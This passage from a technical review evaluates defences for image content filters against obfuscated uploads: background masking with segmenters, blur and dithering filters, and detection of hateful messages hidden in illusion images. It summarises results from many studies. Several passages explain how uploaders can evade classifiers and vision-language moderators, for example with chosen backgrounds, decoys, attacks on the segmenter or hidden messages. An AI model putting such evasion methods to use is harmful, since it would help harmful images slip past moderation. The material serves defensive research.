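The number of pixels removed cannot explain the whole pattern. The 1/√d rule predicts a larger benefit for road signs, which lost three quarters of their pixels, than for everyday objects, which lost less than half. This was true under normal training, but under adversarial training the everyday objects gained more than twice as much as the road signs. Vaishnavi and colleagues suggest that the importance of the removed pixels to the classifier may also matter.

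### Why these figures are an upper bound

Vaishnavi and colleagues gave the classifier oracle masks and let the attacker change only the foreground pixels. They therefore describe their results as an upper bound on what masks can achieve, assuming a system could find the foreground reliably.

Besides removing the attacker's changes, an oracle mask may help by blacking out everything around an object, which clearly shows its outline. The attacker could not move that outline in these experiments. An umbrella or a sheep is often recognisable from its silhouette alone, but road signs come in only a few shapes, so a round outline does little to distinguish one speed limit from another. This could explain why masks helped more on MS-COCO than on GTSRB under adversarial training, and why they raised clean accuracy so much on MS-COCO. Vaishnavi and colleagues did not test this explanation. A classifier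 trained on plain silhouettes would show how much of the accuracy comes from the outline.

The baseline MS-COCO pictures had no masks, but they had already been cropped to a single object using human annotations, which removed most of their surroundings. The results therefore show how much a mask adds to a good crop, and the gain over a full photograph might be larger.

### Full image, box and mask

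In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Ali Borji compared 1,130 full photographs with crops around the labelled object. The photographs came from ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in unusual positions and places, and he drew the crop boxes by hand. Three networks trained on ImageNet classified each version. The attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the full budget in a single step. It is the best possible attack on a linear classifier but fairly weak against a deep network. The table gives robust accuracy.

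| Network | Full image, ε = 2/255 | Box, ε = 2/255 | Full image, ε = 8/255 | Box, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.53% | 3.27% | 0.09% | 1.06% |
| Inception-v3 | 3.18% | 9.03% | 1.42% | 4.87% |
| ResNet-152 | 2.39% | 10.62% | 1.15% | 6.64% |

Cropping improved every result, but even the best network was right less than 7% of the time at the larger budget. Input size cannot explain the improvement, because Borji resized both the full and cropped images to 224 × 224 pixels. He suggests that a full image gives the attacker more pixels that have little to do with the object. Higher clean accuracy is another likely cause. Cropping raised it by about 20 to 30 points on ObjectNet as a whole, so the networks had many more correct labels before the attack.

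Borji then added masks, using 1,000 MS-COCO photographs of the same ten kinds of object that Vaishnavi and colleagues had chosen. On average, the box covered 32.7% of the photograph and the object filled 58.1% of the box, so a mask kept about 19% of the original pixels. He trained three ResNet-18 models, one each on full images, boxes and masked objects, using 700 photographs for training and 300 for testing. Clean accuracy was 66.9% on full images, 78% on boxes and 80.3% on masked objects. The difference between boxes and masks is about seven test images, too few to show that masks are more accurate.

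Under FGSM and a five-step version of PGD, the network trained on masked objects was the most robust, and its advantage grew with the perturbation budget. Borji plots these results but doesn't give exact numbers. He says he used models with similar clean accuracy to make the comparison fair, but 66.9% and 80.3% are far apart, so some of the advantage over the network trained on full images may again come from higher clean accuracy.

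This experiment separates two possible benefits of a mask. In the basic test, the attacker could also change the black area around the object, so the mask did not reduce the number of pixels under attack. The network trained on masked objects was still more robust, which suggests that learning to classify without a background helps in itself. Robustness rose further when Borji also erased the attacker's changes outside the object. Vaishnavi and colleagues tested only the two benefits together.

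Besides small-perturbation attacks, the network trained on masked objects also best withstood 14 kinds of image damage, such as noise and blur, as well as rotation, scaling and sideways shifts. This matters for content filters because many obfuscations are edits of this sort. However, human annotators again supplied the masks, whereas a filter would need a segmenter to find the subject in the damaged or rotated picture.

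Digits and clothing gave similar results. Borji trained small networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of simple clothing pictures, and found that removing the attacker's background changes greatly improved robustness to FGSM. *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports almost perfect robustness on MNIST in the same kind of test when the classifier also used the edges of the digits. White digits on a black background are about the easiest subjects to separate, so these results are weak evidence about photographs. Both works describe the benefit as an upper bound.

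### Masks that the system has to predict

Recent experiments with predicted masks or boxes come closer to a working filter, but they test misleading backgrounds rather than optimised attacks. None of the three studies described here tested an adaptive attack on the segmenter and classifier together. Their results are most relevant to obfuscations that place a forbidden subject in an innocent-looking scene.

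Rubinstein and colleagues tested their region-by-region system, with CLIP as the classifier, on several image datasets with misleading backgrounds. The table shows how much its accuracy depended on choosing the right region.

| Test | No mask | Region chosen by the system | Region chosen with the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
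| ImageNet-D, background images | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% |

The Waterbirds and UrbanCars figures are for the worst-scoring group of pictures. On Waterbirds, using a grey background and a crop gave a gain of about 12 points, but only 3 when the system had to choose the region itself. On ImageNet-D, where backgrounds misled CLIP in most pictures, the gain was still 43 points. Predicted masks can therefore be very useful when the background is the main cause of errors, even if the system sometimes picks the wrong region.

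Removing the background does not fix every error that seems to come from it. On another dataset, CounterAnimals, CLIP was 15 points less accurate on animals in unusual surroundings than on those in their usual ones. With the background removed, the gap was still almost 9 points. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that many of the pictures with unusual backgrounds are harder to classify regardless of background.

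In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) used predicted boxes instead of masks. A detector proposes boxes around objects of any kind and scores how likely each is to contain a whole object. The system multiplies this score by the classifier's confidence in its label for the crop, and keeps the crop with the highest product. They tested the system with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and SigLIP2, a newer model that matches pictures to text. They did not retrain either model for the results below.

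| Test | ConvNeXt, full image | ConvNeXt, crop | SigLIP2, full image | SigLIP2, crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.35% | 82.23% | 82.12% | 77.15% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.33% | 76.40% | 74.40% | 57.33% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.36% | 29.99% | 60.93% | 64.63% |
| ObjectNet | 25.70% | 39.25% | 60.68% | 59.44% |

ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. Cropping almost tripled ConvNeXt's accuracy on it, and further training on crops raised it to 37.95%. SigLIP2 started with much higher accuracy and gained less than 4 points, while losing 5 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Removing the background may therefore help a platform with a modern model less than older experiments suggest, and reduce accuracy on ordinary uploads more.

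Little of ConvNeXt's gain on ObjectNet came from the detector. Cropping each picture to its centre, without looking for an object, raised accuracy from 25.70% to 37.53%, nearly as much as the predicted boxes did. On ImageNet-A, the same crop reached only 13.77%, so the detector clearly mattered there.

The losses on Hard ImageNet, where objects usually appear in typical surroundings, came partly from poor bounding boxes. When Janouskova and colleagues used the correct label to help the detector find the object, combining the crop with the full image went from slightly less accurate than using the full image alone to slightly more accurate. In other cases the background helps identify the object. ConvNeXt identified 47.57% of fungi from full photographs but only 44.96% from crops, even after training on crops. Janouskova and colleagues point out that many species grow in particular surroundings,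 though the detector also located fungi less reliably.

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* tests a learned soft mask on ImageNet-A and on objects pasted onto randomly chosen backgrounds. In two of its selected examples, an ordinary classifier mistook toilet tissue for an albatross and a football helmet for a snowmobile. The network trained with masks labelled both correctly, even when it was given the whole picture. As in Borji's experiment, some of the benefit may come from training with masks rather than from applying them to each new image.

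Cropping removes useful context, so Janouskova and colleagues classify both the crop and the full image and keep the label with the higher weighted confidence. For SigLIP2, this brought accuracy back to 82.41% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and raised it to 65.87% on ImageNet-A. The method did worse than cropping alone on Spawrious, a set of artificial dog pictures whose backgrounds change between training and testing. ConvNeXt scored 37.91% on full images and 94.31% on crops after training on crops. Combining the two lowered the score to 82.95%, because the full image sometimes produced a wrong label with the higher weighted confidence. An uploader could try to cause this error more often by choosing the background deliberately.

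## Where background removal fails

Background removal deletes only what lies outside the mask and leaves every pixel inside it as the uploader left it, so even a perfect mask is little help against some obfuscations. The table below uses a photograph of a handgun on a desk as its example.

| Type | Example | What a perfect mask removes | What reaches the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | The photograph pasted into a beach scene | The beach and the desk | The gun, blurred if the system has to enlarge it |
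| Patch or overlay | Half-transparent text across the full frame | The text beside the gun | The text over the gun |
| Whole image | Inverted colours | The inverted desk | The gun in inverted colours |
| Subject | Stripes painted on the gun | The desk, which the uploader had not altered | The gun with all its stripes |

Changing only the subject's pixels can be enough to fool a classifier. When Vaishnavi and colleagues attacked only those pixels, a normally trained network classified about 3% of images of everyday objects correctly, even with oracle masks to remove the background.

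An uploader who alters the subject risks making it hard to recognise. *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of bears with changes of up to 40/255 per pixel. The bears are still obvious when the changes are on the background, but the content becomes ambiguous when the same changes are on the bears. Masking out the background therefore removes the region where an attacker has the most freedom. But Tong and colleagues considered an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion, whereas an uploader with a willing audience only needs to keep the subject recognisable. People can easily recognise a striped gun, for example. To handle changes like this, a platform needs either different preprocessing or a classifier trained to cope with them.

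### When the mask is wrong

A real segmenter sometimes cuts away part of the subject, keeps the wrong object or finds nothing. Let s be the chance that it produces a usable mask, a the classifier's accuracy with a usable mask, and b its accuracy without one. Then:

accuracy = s·a + (1 − s)·b

If the same classifier has accuracy u on unmasked images, and a is greater than u, masking pays off when:

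s > (u − b) ÷ (a − b)

As a hypothetical example, suppose that a = 0.85, b = 0.20 and u = 0.60 on obfuscated images. The break-even value of s is then 0.40/0.65, or about 0.62. If 80% of the images have usable masks, accuracy rises to 0.72. If only half do, it falls to about 0.53, which is worse than leaving the images unprocessed.

Clean images are easier to segment, but masking them helps less. If s = 0.97, a = 0.88 and b is still 0.20, accuracy is about 0.86, compared with 0.90 unmasked. Half of this loss comes from the 3% of bad masks and half from classifying subjects without their surroundings. If masks raise accuracy by 12 points on obfuscated images and lower it by 4 on clean ones, they improve overall accuracy only when more than about a quarter of all uploads are obfuscated, which is unlikely on an ordinary platform. A platform might still use masks, because missing a forbidden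 image can be worse than misjudging an innocent one.

The value of b depends partly on what the system does when it finds no subject. Malèna passes such pictures as harmless, so b is zero for any forbidden picture in which it finds nobody. In the example above, b = 0 would raise the break-even s to 0.71. The obvious remedy is to classify the full image whenever segmentation fails, which replaces b with a value close to u, so the system does no worse than one without masking. But this works only when the system detects the failure, and it won't detect one when it produces a neat, high-confidence mask around the wrong object.

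*Segment to Recognize Robustly* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2024), which predates their work on predicted boxes, measured both the errors and the remedy. The OWL detector finds a box that matches a text prompt, and SAM turns the box into a mask. They tested this on Hard ImageNet and two smaller sets, one of 226 pictures with unusual surroundings, such as a volleyball on snow, and one of 99 pictures with almost uniform backgrounds. In most tests, the classifier received a crop around the mask, with the background inside the crop left in place.

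| Input to the classifier | Hard ImageNet | Unusual surroundings | Uniform backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 97.31% | 80.88% | 89.70% |
| Subject, human-drawn mask | 98.03% | 88.23% | 95.76% |
| Subject, correct label as the prompt | 98.00% | 87.61% | 94.95% |
| Subject, guessed labels as prompts, full image if segmentation fails | 94.21% | 79.82% | 90.10% |
| Subject, guessed labels as prompts, no fallback | 81.07% | 65.49% | 66.67% |

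The subject alone beat the full image on all three sets when the mask was good, but did worse on two of them with masks that a working system could produce. OWL and SAM produced masks for 90% of the Hard ImageNet images, and the fallback raised the score there by 13 points. The missing 10% can't explain a gain that large, so either masks were missing more often in the test set or the fallback also replaced low-confidence masks, as its design allows.

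Accuracy fell mainly when the system had to guess what to look for, using the full-image classifier's most likely labels. When the prompt was the correct label, OWL and SAM did almost as well as the human annotators. Guessing this way is a poor fit for a content filter, because a background that fools the full-image classifier can also keep the right label out of the search. A filter can avoid this by always searching for the same few things, such as people and weapons. Janouskova and colleagues used the fixed prompts "mushroom" and "full dog" on their mushroom and dog datasets, and masks were rarely missing.

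### Segmenters on altered images

An obfuscation that causes the classifier to make errors may also cause the segmenter to make them, and s then drops on the images that the mask is supposed to help classify. Segmenters are usually scored by *mean intersection over union* (mIoU), the area shared by the predicted and correct regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes.

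*ActiveSAM* (Tran and Shen, 2026) tests a system built on SAM 3, with SAM 3's weights unchanged, on four of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions at the highest severity. The table compares it with CorrCLIP, a 2025 system that combines CLIP with older segmentation models. Of the six tests, VOC21 is the closest to separating a subject from its surroundings, because it has 20 kinds of object and a background class.

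| Condition | ActiveSAM, mean of six tests | ActiveSAM, VOC21 | CorrCLIP, mean of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65.8% | 83.4% | 54.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 48.5% | 66.2% | 16.0% |
| Motion blur | 54.5% | 70.0% | 35.2% |
| JPEG compression | 58.2% | 77.1% | 43.6% |
| Fog | 62.6% | 81.9% | 42.6% |

Heavy noise lowered ActiveSAM's score by about a quarter and CorrCLIP's by about 70%. A platform that judged background removal by older segmenters would therefore underrate it. Noise still matters because it was the most common alteration in the advertisements that Malèna found. None of these scores can be used directly as s, because they penalise misnaming a region as well as outlining it wrongly, and a mask with an overlap of 66% may or may not be good enough for the classifier.

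Milder damage does less harm. *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (2026) reports that the original SAM lost very little on street scenes with reduced contrast or added fog, up to the third of five severity levels. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) compared several text-guided segmenters on 15 corruptions and found none much more robust than the rest, though methods that first propose whole regions did worse than methods that label pixels one by one, because noise could spoil the mask for an entire region. That comparison predates SAM 3, so its finding that none stands out may no longer hold.

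*ROSE-SAM3* (2026), a paper on satellite images, lists earlier robustness tests for segmenters and related models. Nearly all of them use natural damage, such as fog and camera shake, rather than changes an uploader would choose. The exception is an evaluation of SAM by Qiao and colleagues, which included style changes and partly covered objects, both of which resemble real obfuscations.

Research on camouflaged animals suggests what an uploader might achieve by deliberately hiding the subject from a segmenter. *SeamCam* (2026) ran the text-guided detector Grounding DINO and the segmenter SAM 2 on photographs of animals. Covering part of an animal did not reliably defeat them, probably because their training images contained many partly hidden objects. Animals in full view that matched their surroundings were harder, and the detector gave them low confidence. An uploader could produce the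 same effect by recolouring only the background to match the subject. This would also tend to make the subject harder for people to see, since *SeamCam*'s camouflage score, which is derived from these detections, agreed with human judgements on 78.8% of 2,290 pairs.

Decoys may take the uploader less effort. *Look Where Camouflage Breaks* (2026) shows a specialist detector masking a striped object with strong colours and missing the animal it was supposed to find. In another picture, a ghost pipefish had the same texture as the rock beside it, and the mask included both. If a filter classifies only one region, a bright decoy could draw the mask away from the forbidden content. Classifying every region, as Malèna does with people, protects against this as long as the segmenter finds the real subject.

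Developers can also make the segmenter more robust. On degraded medical images, SAM tends to break its masks into fragments or leave out part of the target. *RobustMedSAM* (2026) adapts SAM to such images and gets cleaner, more continuous masks. Its overlap score on clean images was 0.620, almost the same as SAM's 0.621. A variant that also adjusted SAM's image encoder fell to 0.470, so a platform that adapts a segmenter to obfuscated uploads should also test it on clean images.

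### The segmenter as a target

An attacker can cause the failures described so far without knowing anything about the segmenter. But the segmenter, like the classifier, is a neural network, so an attacker can also search for changes that mislead it. Tong and colleagues raise this objection to Vaishnavi and colleagues' masks and to a similar defence that blurs the background. Both defences depend on reliable segmentation when the image is classified, which leaves them open to any attack on segmentation.

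An attack on the mask can shrink or enlarge it. If the mask shrinks until it excludes the subject, the classifier receives an empty picture and has nothing to flag. If it grows to cover the whole frame, the obfuscated background comes back. Falling back to the full image when the mask is empty also restores that background, so it helps only if the full-image classifier can handle the obfuscation.

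Altered images can also make current segmenters fail. In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that such images cut the average mIoU of SAM 3 and related models to below 5% when the models are given text prompts.

Hang and colleagues' untested proposal to combine several segmenters would make this kind of attack harder. Tong and colleagues prefer to leave the segmenter out of the deployed system and use masks only during adversarial training, to allow larger perturbations in the background than on the subject. The trained classifier takes the whole image, including the background, so an attacker has no mask to attack, but the defence then depends on how well the classifier has learned to withstand background changes.

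### What the background contributes

Removing the background discards useful information, even when the mask is perfect and nobody attacks it. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues measured how much in *Noise or Signal* (2020). They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and made versions with the subject removed or moved to a different background. Networks trained only on backgrounds still named the correct class about 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing.

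The background also affected predictions when the subject was present. Xiao and colleagues pasted each subject onto a background from a picture of the same class, and then onto one from a random class. Accuracy fell by 13 to 22 points from the first version to the second for networks trained on the nine classes, and by 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. Both versions have the same cut-and-paste flaws, so the drop comes from the change of background.

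For about 35% of images, a network classified the original photograph correctly but got the same subject wrong against a random background. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the network needs the backgrounds to classify these images correctly. The share would probably be lower with a blank fill, because a random background is more likely than plain grey to mislead the network. The networks were also trained on a fairly small set of about 45,000 pictures.

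The same experiments also give a strong reason to remove backgrounds. For 87.5% of the subjects, Xiao and colleagues could find a background that made the network choose the background's class. The background from one insect photograph made the network classify up to 52% of other subjects as insects. An uploader can do this with any image editor and some time. Training on images with swapped backgrounds also reduces the network's dependence on backgrounds, without any mask.

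Removing the background can discard information that a content filter needs. A syringe in a clinic looks much the same as one on the floor of a public toilet once it has been cut out of the image. Whether to keep the background depends on who chose it. In an honest photograph it is evidence about the subject, but in an obfuscated one an attacker may have chosen it to deceive the classifier.

### Putting the background back

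*Segment to Recognize Robustly* tries to keep both the information and the protection. The system, which Janouskova and colleagues call S2R2, splits the picture into subject and background and gives each to its own classifier. It then combines the two sets of scores. One of several methods they tried is a weighted average, where z₁ and z₂ are the raw scores for a label from the two classifiers:

combined score = α·z₁ + (1 − α)·z₂

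The developers usually rescale each classifier's scores so that the more overconfident one doesn't dominate. They then choose the α between 0 and 1 that gives the best accuracy on a separate set of images. Because each classifier trains separately, the subject classifier cannot learn to rely on the scenery.

The next table gives the results. The last column is a control that combines the votes of two ordinary full-image classifiers with different random starting points. FungiTastic contains photographs of mushrooms and other fungi.

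| Test | Full image | Subject | Background | Subject and background | Two full-image classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FungiTastic | 43.50% | 44.00% | 23.76% | 46.74% | 47.75% |
| Hard ImageNet | 97.31% | 94.21% | 96.21% | 98.03% | 97.87% |
| Hard ImageNet, unusual surroundings | 80.88% | 79.82% | 79.03% | 84.34% | 83.85% |
| Stanford Dogs | 88.52% | 89.95% | 50.79% | 89.74% | 90.33% |
| Spawrious | 38.73% | 95.44% | 2.42% | 88.44% | 38.07% |

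On every dataset except Spawrious, recombining the subject and background beat a single full-image classifier by 0.7 to 3.5 points. But two full-image classifiers did about as well, so most of this gain may come from using two networks instead of one. Combining the subject with the full image was slightly better than either on FungiTastic (48.72%) and Stanford Dogs (91.45%), but on Spawrious it reached only 84.23%, less than the subject and background together.

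The background scores on Hard ImageNet include cases that used the fallback to the full image. The fallback is not the main reason for the high score, because the background classifier reached 95.33% with human-drawn masks. The main reason may be the subject's outline, which is still visible as a hole in the background.

The Spawrious test set gives each dog breed the background that another breed had in training. Of these tests, it is the closest to an uploader choosing the background. Adding the background to the subject lowered accuracy on Spawrious by 7 points. The background classifier scored 2.42%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four breeds, because it had learned associations that were wrong for the test set.

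S2R2 has an option that limits the damage by ignoring the background when the subject classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the system takes the more confident of the two answers. A filter could go further and let the background increase suspicion but never reduce it, though this would cause more false alarms.

Context can also come from outside the image. On FungiTastic, adding the habitat where the fungus was found raised the subject classifier's score from 44.00% to 48.22%, about as much as the best combination with the full image did. A platform could similarly use an account's history, which an uploader cannot change by editing the image.

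### Running cost

A segmenter usually needs far more computation than the classifier it protects. ResNet-50 performs about 4 billion multiply-add operations on an image 224 pixels wide. *PicoSAM3* (2026) reports 2.97 trillion for the largest version of the original SAM, more than 700 times as many.

The time per image varies widely with the model and the hardware. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) reports 30 milliseconds for an image with over 100 objects on an H200, an expensive data-centre processor. *Semantic-Fast-SAM* (2026) timed several systems on an older consumer graphics card, the RTX 3090. The table also includes figures from Tran and Shen, converted from images per second.

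| Segmenter | Hardware | Time per image | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | H200 | 30 ms | Carion and colleagues |
| SAM 3 within ActiveSAM, on VOC21 | RTX 5090 | 107 ms | Tran and Shen |
| OneFormer | RTX 3090 | 60 ms | *Semantic-Fast-SAM* |
| Semantic-Fast-SAM | RTX 3090 | 80 ms | *Semantic-Fast-SAM* |
| Original SAM, with labels for every region | RTX 3090 | 1,650 ms | *Semantic-Fast-SAM* |
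| PicoSAM3 | Processor inside a camera sensor | 12 ms | *PicoSAM3* |

A platform with 10 million uploads a day would need about four H200s running around the clock at 30 milliseconds per image, or about 190 of the older cards at 1,650 milliseconds. SAM 3 slows down on weaker hardware. In *Eye image segmentation using visual and concept prompts with Segment Anything Model* (2026), it processed 13 frames per second on the fastest of three machines but only 0.6 on the slowest.

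A filter can save time by searching for fewer things. Text-guided segmenters do extra work for each prompt, so ActiveSAM first checks a small copy of the picture to see which prompts are worth pursuing. Across eight test sets, this cut the average time from 521 to 184 milliseconds with almost no change in mIoU. A filter that looks only for people and weapons would probably gain less, because its list of prompts is already short.

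Smaller models are another option, but shrinking only one part may not help much. *Lightweight Distillation of SAM 3 and DINOv3 for Edge-Deployable Individual-Level Livestock Monitoring* (2026) replaced SAM 3's image encoder with one that had an eleventh as many parameters. The time per video frame fell by only a quarter, from 408 to 310 milliseconds, because the rest of the process was unchanged. *PicoSAM3*, a complete small model with 1.37 million parameters, scored higher than the largest SAM on ordinary photographs (65.5% mIoU compared with 53.6%). Its reported scores do not show whether such a small segmenter would work on obfuscated ones.

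As Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge, S2R2 needs a detector and several classifiers for each picture, in addition to the segmenter. Running all of these only on pictures where a platform's ordinary classifier is unsure could save money, but it would miss the most successful obfuscations, which that classifier confidently passes. The platform could avoid this problem by choosing pictures based on something the obfuscation cannot alter, such as earlier violations by the same account, though it would then miss first-time offenders.

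## Filters, restored images and other preprocessing

A subject mask cannot remove an alteration on the subject. Other preprocessing defences work on the whole image, or look for the alteration instead of the subject. The obfuscations each defence can undo depend largely on what it discards.

| Method | What it discards | Alterations likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Blur, median filter, JPEG compression | Fine detail | Banners, tints, rotation |
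| Fewer colour levels, dithering | Small differences in brightness and colour | Banners, strong tints, rotation |
| Patch removal, inpainting | Regions that look suspicious | Anything the search misses |
| Diffusion purification | Whatever the added noise drowns out | Large changes to many pixels |

### Simple filters

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

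T(x)_jk = Σ w_uv · x_(j+u)(k+v), where the weights w_uv add up to 1

If an attacker has raised some pixels by ε and lowered their neighbours by ε, a filter that averages neighbouring pixels largely cancels the changes. Averaging does not remove a blue tint across the whole picture, because the average of equal changes is the same change. A median filter takes the middle value in the neighbourhood instead of the average, so it removes isolated specks and keeps edges sharper. JPEG compression describes each small block of the picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and stores the fine ones less precisely.

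Reducing the number of colour levels treats each pixel separately. With K evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1, every value moves to the nearest level:

Q(x) = round((K − 1) · x) ÷ (K − 1)

For K = 3, the levels are 0, 0.5 and 1, and any value between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes 0.5. A change of 3/255 disappears unless it moves the pixel's value past one of those two thresholds, 0.25 or 0.75. If the pixel values are evenly spread, about 2.4% of them cross a threshold, but each of those changes by 0.5, so the average change is still 3/255.

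Dithering rounds pixel values while preserving the average brightness of each area. The Floyd–Steinberg method goes through the picture row by row, rounds each pixel to the nearest level and passes the rounding error on to neighbours it has not reached yet. With three levels, a light grey area at 0.6 becomes a pattern with roughly four pixels at 0.5 for every one at 1. Blurring the image afterwards smooths the dots away.

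In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) put these filters in front of an unchanged vision transformer, DINOv2, and tested it on photographs of everyday objects with a perturbation budget of 3/255. Both attacks in the table used full knowledge of the classifier but were non-adaptive. PGD is the kind of attack Vaishnavi and colleagues used on masked images. SIA is harder to filter out because it searches for perturbations that still work after the image is resized, rotated or covered in noise.

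| Filter | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| JPEG compression | 94.63% | 52.69% | 2.75% |
| Blur | 90.83% | 88.60% | 69.72% |
| 3 colour levels | 85.85% | 80.08% | 65.66% |
| 3 levels with dithering | 91.74% | 87.81% | 75.23% |
| 3 levels with dithering, then blur | 90.83% | 88.99% | 79.55% |
| 20 levels with dithering | 94.89% | 7.86% | 0.66% |

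Blur alone provided most of the protection. Dithering before the blur added 10 percentage points of accuracy against SIA without lowering clean accuracy further. The number of dithering levels matters a great deal. With 20 levels, the attack remained almost as effective, while 2 levels without a blur reduced clean accuracy to 27.52%. An adaptive version of SIA lowered accuracy for three levels with blur only slightly, to 77.33%, but it simulated only the dithering, so a better attack might lower accuracy further.

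The filters also helped PaliGemma, a vision-language model of the general kind that newer moderation systems use. Three-level dithering raised its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about pictures from 70.97% to 88.33% under SIA, but lowered it from 95.94% to 92.29% on clean pictures.

Results for one classifier may not carry over to another. Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, tested six filters on ResNet50 and on two networks designed for phones and cameras, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. The two small networks save computation by filtering each channel separately before combining the channels. The researchers used a non-adaptive attack again, single-step FGSM, on 500 images that all three networks classified correctly. The table gives the share of images that each filter recovered at the smallest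 budget, with the best setting for ResNet50.

| Filter | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 colour levels | 52.23% | 16.30% | 0.20% |
| Blur, then JPEG | 31.21% | 25.99% | 0.00% |
| Blur | 29.09% | 17.62% | 0.40% |
| Median filter | 22.08% | 13.22% | 0.00% |
| JPEG compression | 22.08% | 18.28% | 0.60% |
| Shrinking to half size and enlarging | 15.71% | 5.51% | 0.40% |

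The percentages appear to be shares of the images on which the attack had succeeded (52.23% is 246 out of 471), so they measure recovery rather than robust accuracy. At larger budgets, every filter recovered less than 9% for MobileNetV2.

Mukta and colleagues attribute the differences to the design of the small networks. Three networks are too few to establish this, and the figures for EfficientNetB0 may be unreliable. Its measured image quality stayed at the same very low value regardless of the attack, which they attribute to how the network rescales its input. If the rescaling also distorted the attack or the filters, the near-zero recovery is weak evidence about the architecture. The smallest attack budget is also odd, because it equals about an eighth of one brightness step and an ordinary image file stores only whole steps.

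Filters can also greatly reduce accuracy on clean images. Across 14 settings, they lowered EfficientNetB0's clean accuracy by an average of 23 points, and reducing images to 16 colour levels lowered it by 43. DINOv2 lost only 9 points with 3 colour levels. A platform therefore has to measure the loss on its own classifier. Running time is not an obstacle, since the three filters timed took between 0.02 and 0.74 milliseconds per image, compared with at least 390 milliseconds for the networks on an ordinary processor.

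Mukta and colleagues suggest using the filters to detect attacks instead. The system would classify the picture with and without the filter and reject it if the two sets of label probabilities p_i differ by more than some threshold:

δ = Σ |p_i(x) − p_i(T(x))|, over all labels i

But they also say the filters change the output for clean images and leave it largely unchanged for attacked ones. If that is right, a large δ would indicate a clean image. Their experiment does not show whether it is right, because it recorded only whether attacked images returned to the correct label. An output that moved from one wrong label to another would have counted as no recovery, however large δ was.

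Commercial services vary just as much in how they respond to blur. Bethany, Seong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Targeted Obfuscation of Adversarial Unsafe Images*, computed attacks on a substitute network and sent 50 explicit images to five detectors. Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes, cut Microsoft's detection rate from 96% to 68% and Amazon's from 90% to 50%. The researchers then added a blur to strengthen the attack, but it worked as a defence for these two services, raising Microsoft's rate to 94% and Amazon's to 74%. Google's rate stayed at 76%. The blur did strengthen the attack on Clarifai, whose rate fell from 22% to 4%.

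All these experiments used computed perturbations. Blur and median filters might also help against visible noise, but none of the three studies tested this.

### Filters that reveal a hidden message

A filter helps against some obfuscations by removing the harmless part of the image. For example, an image generator can produce a harmless scene whose light and dark areas form a word or symbol, which people notice when they step back or shrink the image. A subject mask doesn't help here because the message runs across the whole scene, and cutting away the background would remove part of it.

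Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, made 1,860 such pictures by hiding 62 hateful words and symbols in 30 scenes. Annotators could read the message in 1,571 of them, though in 540 only after blurring or shrinking the picture. None of six moderation classifiers flagged more than 24.5% of either the words or the symbols. The vision-language model GPT-4o recognised all of the messages as hateful when they were shown plainly, but only about 3% when they were hidden. Qu and colleagues trace the failure to the image encoder. In CLIP, which several of the open-source models use, pictures of the same scene had similar encodings whatever message they contained.

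The best filter they found was a blur followed by *histogram equalisation*, which spreads the brightness values across the full range:

new brightness of a pixel with value v = (number of pixels with value ≤ v) ÷ (number of pixels)

The blur removes the details of the scene, and the equalisation strengthens the faint differences that remain. With this filter, detection rose from 21% to 82% for Q16, an open-source classifier, and from 3% to 70% for GPT-4o. These rates cover only hateful images, so they do not measure how many harmless images would be flagged.

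Retraining did better. Qu and colleagues trained a CLIP classifier on the hateful illusions and about as many harmless ones, and it labelled 93.8% of the test images correctly. When they trained only a small part of the system and kept CLIP fixed, accuracy was no higher than 63.7%.

Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, keep CLIP fixed but give it several filtered copies of each picture. Their system, Adaptive View Retrieval, works as follows:

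1. Make seven views of the picture.
2. Encode each view with CLIP.
3. Use a small trained network to give each view a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
4. Compare each view with the same view of stored templates, which are reference pictures of known words and symbols.
5. Pass the weighted combination of encodings to another small network, which decides whether the picture is harmful.

The views are the original, a version with stronger contrast, a version with edges joined into closed outlines, a heavily smoothed version and three *figure-ground* views. To make these three, the system splits the picture into light and dark areas at an automatically chosen brightness threshold, then produces the silhouette, its inverse, and the original colours inside the silhouette on a neutral background. This is much cruder than segmentation with SAM because it uses no knowledge of objects, but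 a hidden symbol is often just an arrangement of light and dark.

The match between picture x and template j is:

S_j(x) = τ · Σ α_k(x) · sim_k(x, j), over all views k

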